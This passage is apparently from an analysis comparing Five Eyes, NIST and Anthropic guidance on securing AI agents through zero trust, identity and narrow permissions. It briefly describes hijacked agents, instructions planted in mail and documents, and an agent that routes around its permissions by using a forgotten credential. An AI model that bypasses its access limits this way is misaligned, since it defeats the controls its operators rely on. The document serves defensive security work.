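- Structural risks come from connecting agents to one another and to outside tools. One agent may invent a fact, and the next may accept it as true.
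- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what went wrong. If several agents together approve a payment, scattered logs may not reveal which of them made the mistake.

Zero trust deals most directly with the first two groups. For example, checking every request would stop an attacker from relying on an old approval. It would do little to stop an agent from passing on an invented fact, because the agent may be authorized to send the message.

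The agencies nevertheless want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and they name zero trust and NIST's 2020 standard. They reason that proven principles apply because agents are still IT systems running on ordinary hardware and networks. They also acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. These positions are compatible because buying a special product for agents won't fix a lack of decent access control, but companies with good access control still have a gap to fill.

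The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them by how well they work, even though the evidence for them varies. Experiments support giving agents narrow permissions for each task, at least when someone can write the right limits. The guidance also suggests having several agents jointly approve actions of moderate risk, but there is less reason to trust this because agents that run on the same model may share its weaknesses.

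### Only low-risk tasks

In the introduction to their guidance, the agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, they say that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks. The body of the guidance recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages, and requiring a person's approval before high-impact actions. Neither recommendation would make much sense if agents were never to do anything risky. It is therefore unclear whether the agencies want agents kept to low-risk tasks permanently or only at first.

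Taken literally, the limit would rule out many of the tasks vendors sell agents for. Customer records and business mail are often sensitive, and an agent that can change a supplier's bank details is not low-risk. ASD's ACSC and its partners even suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

The agencies advise restricting an agent's tasks as well as using existing controls, which suggests they are not confident that those controls could contain a hijacked agent. They explain that methods for evaluating agents are still developing, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate the agents' security reliably. The controls might therefore work better than anyone can currently verify. Until the methods improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise being able to reverse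 an action over efficiency.

"Nearly impossible" seems too strong for some controls. A company can test whether its database refuses a payment to an unlisted account, and the result won't depend on how an attacker words an email. It is much harder to predict how an agent will behave when it reads text nobody has tested it on.

The agencies also have reasons for caution that an ordinary business may not share. They write partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose failures can hurt many people, and they don't bear the loss when a company goes without a useful agent. A retailer could reasonably let an agent issue small refunds if something outside the agent limits the total.

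### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is taking a narrower approach, focusing on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) explains that NIST would build the demonstration in its own labs with commercially available technology, then publish a practical guide.

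The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency announces that it has released a summary of the comments and will accept further feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of AI.)

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on those comments and on talks with people in the field. They describe five common practices that cause trouble:

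- People give agents their own passwords.
- Developers give agents keys that stay valid for a long time.
- Companies grant access that is too broad.
- Employees run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.
- Companies rely too heavily on people to approve what agents do.

Most of these problems are decades old, and Fisher and Galluzzo argue that existing standards provide much of the remedy. They recommend short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and DPoP, which ties a token to its rightful holder. Newer standards could help limit what a token permits. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request a much more specific permission than an ordinary OAuth token carries. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to help narrow an agent's authority each time it hands work to another agent.

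Fisher and Galluzzo concede that although zero trust is increasingly common, some of its principles are not yet routine everywhere. One of these, granting access only when a task requires it, would help the most with agents. They also warn that an agent blocked by its permissions may look for another way to reach its goal, perhaps by using a forgotten credential. A company that narrows its agents' permissions therefore also has to remove forgotten passwords and keys from its systems.

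Fisher and Galluzzo are warier of human approval than the Five Eyes agencies are. Attackers sometimes send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one just to stop the prompts, and Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to form the same habit if agents ask for approval too often. One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", in which a person approves an agent's intended actions in advance. That might also reveal harmful combinations of steps, which many of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers missed.

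One reader objected in a comment on the post that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The forged invoice is an example of the same problem.

Companies that responded to a separate NIST consultation on agent security mostly asked for similar controls. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those calling for agents to have their own verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and a way to withdraw access at machine speed. The institute found general agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their agreement is better evidence of where the market is heading than of what stops attacks.

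### Anthropic's framework, and the missing tests

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a framework with three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Companies choose a tier according to their maturity and tolerance for risk. The framework sets out eight phases of work, from giving agents identities to protecting their memory. Like NIST and the Five Eyes agencies, Anthropic wants each agent to have a cryptographic identity and only the permissions it needs.

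Anthropic is more explicit than the NIST post about the limits of identity and access controls. It warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions, and Microsoft has similarly warned that a hijacked agent's actions may stay within its permissions. Anthropic also says monitoring should account for attackers who succeed by trying repeatedly, which fits the test results on persistent attackers.

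The advice differs mainly on how much companies should let agents do. The Five Eyes agencies start by restricting the tasks agents are given, while Anthropic assumes companies will deploy autonomous agents and offers them stronger controls as they advance. Anthropic sells the models that run such agents, so it has an obvious interest in its approach. That doesn't make the approach wrong, but a company whose agent handles payments should want more than the developer's assurance that a higher tier of controls is safe enough.

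None of the three documents (the Five Eyes guidance, Fisher and Galluzzo's post, and Anthropic's announcement) gives test results showing how many attacks its recommendations prevent. Expert advice can still be useful without such results, because experts know how earlier systems failed and can tell a company which weaknesses to fix first. Agreement between agencies with nothing to sell deserves more weight than agreement between vendors. But the experts have read much of the same research and follow many of the same standards, so their agreement on narrow permissions is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

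NIST could supply some of the missing evidence by planting instructions in its demonstration's mail and documents, then running the same tasks with and without each control. This would show how well the controls contain a hijacked agent. Showing only that several vendors' products work together would help companies install them, but it wouldn't test containment.
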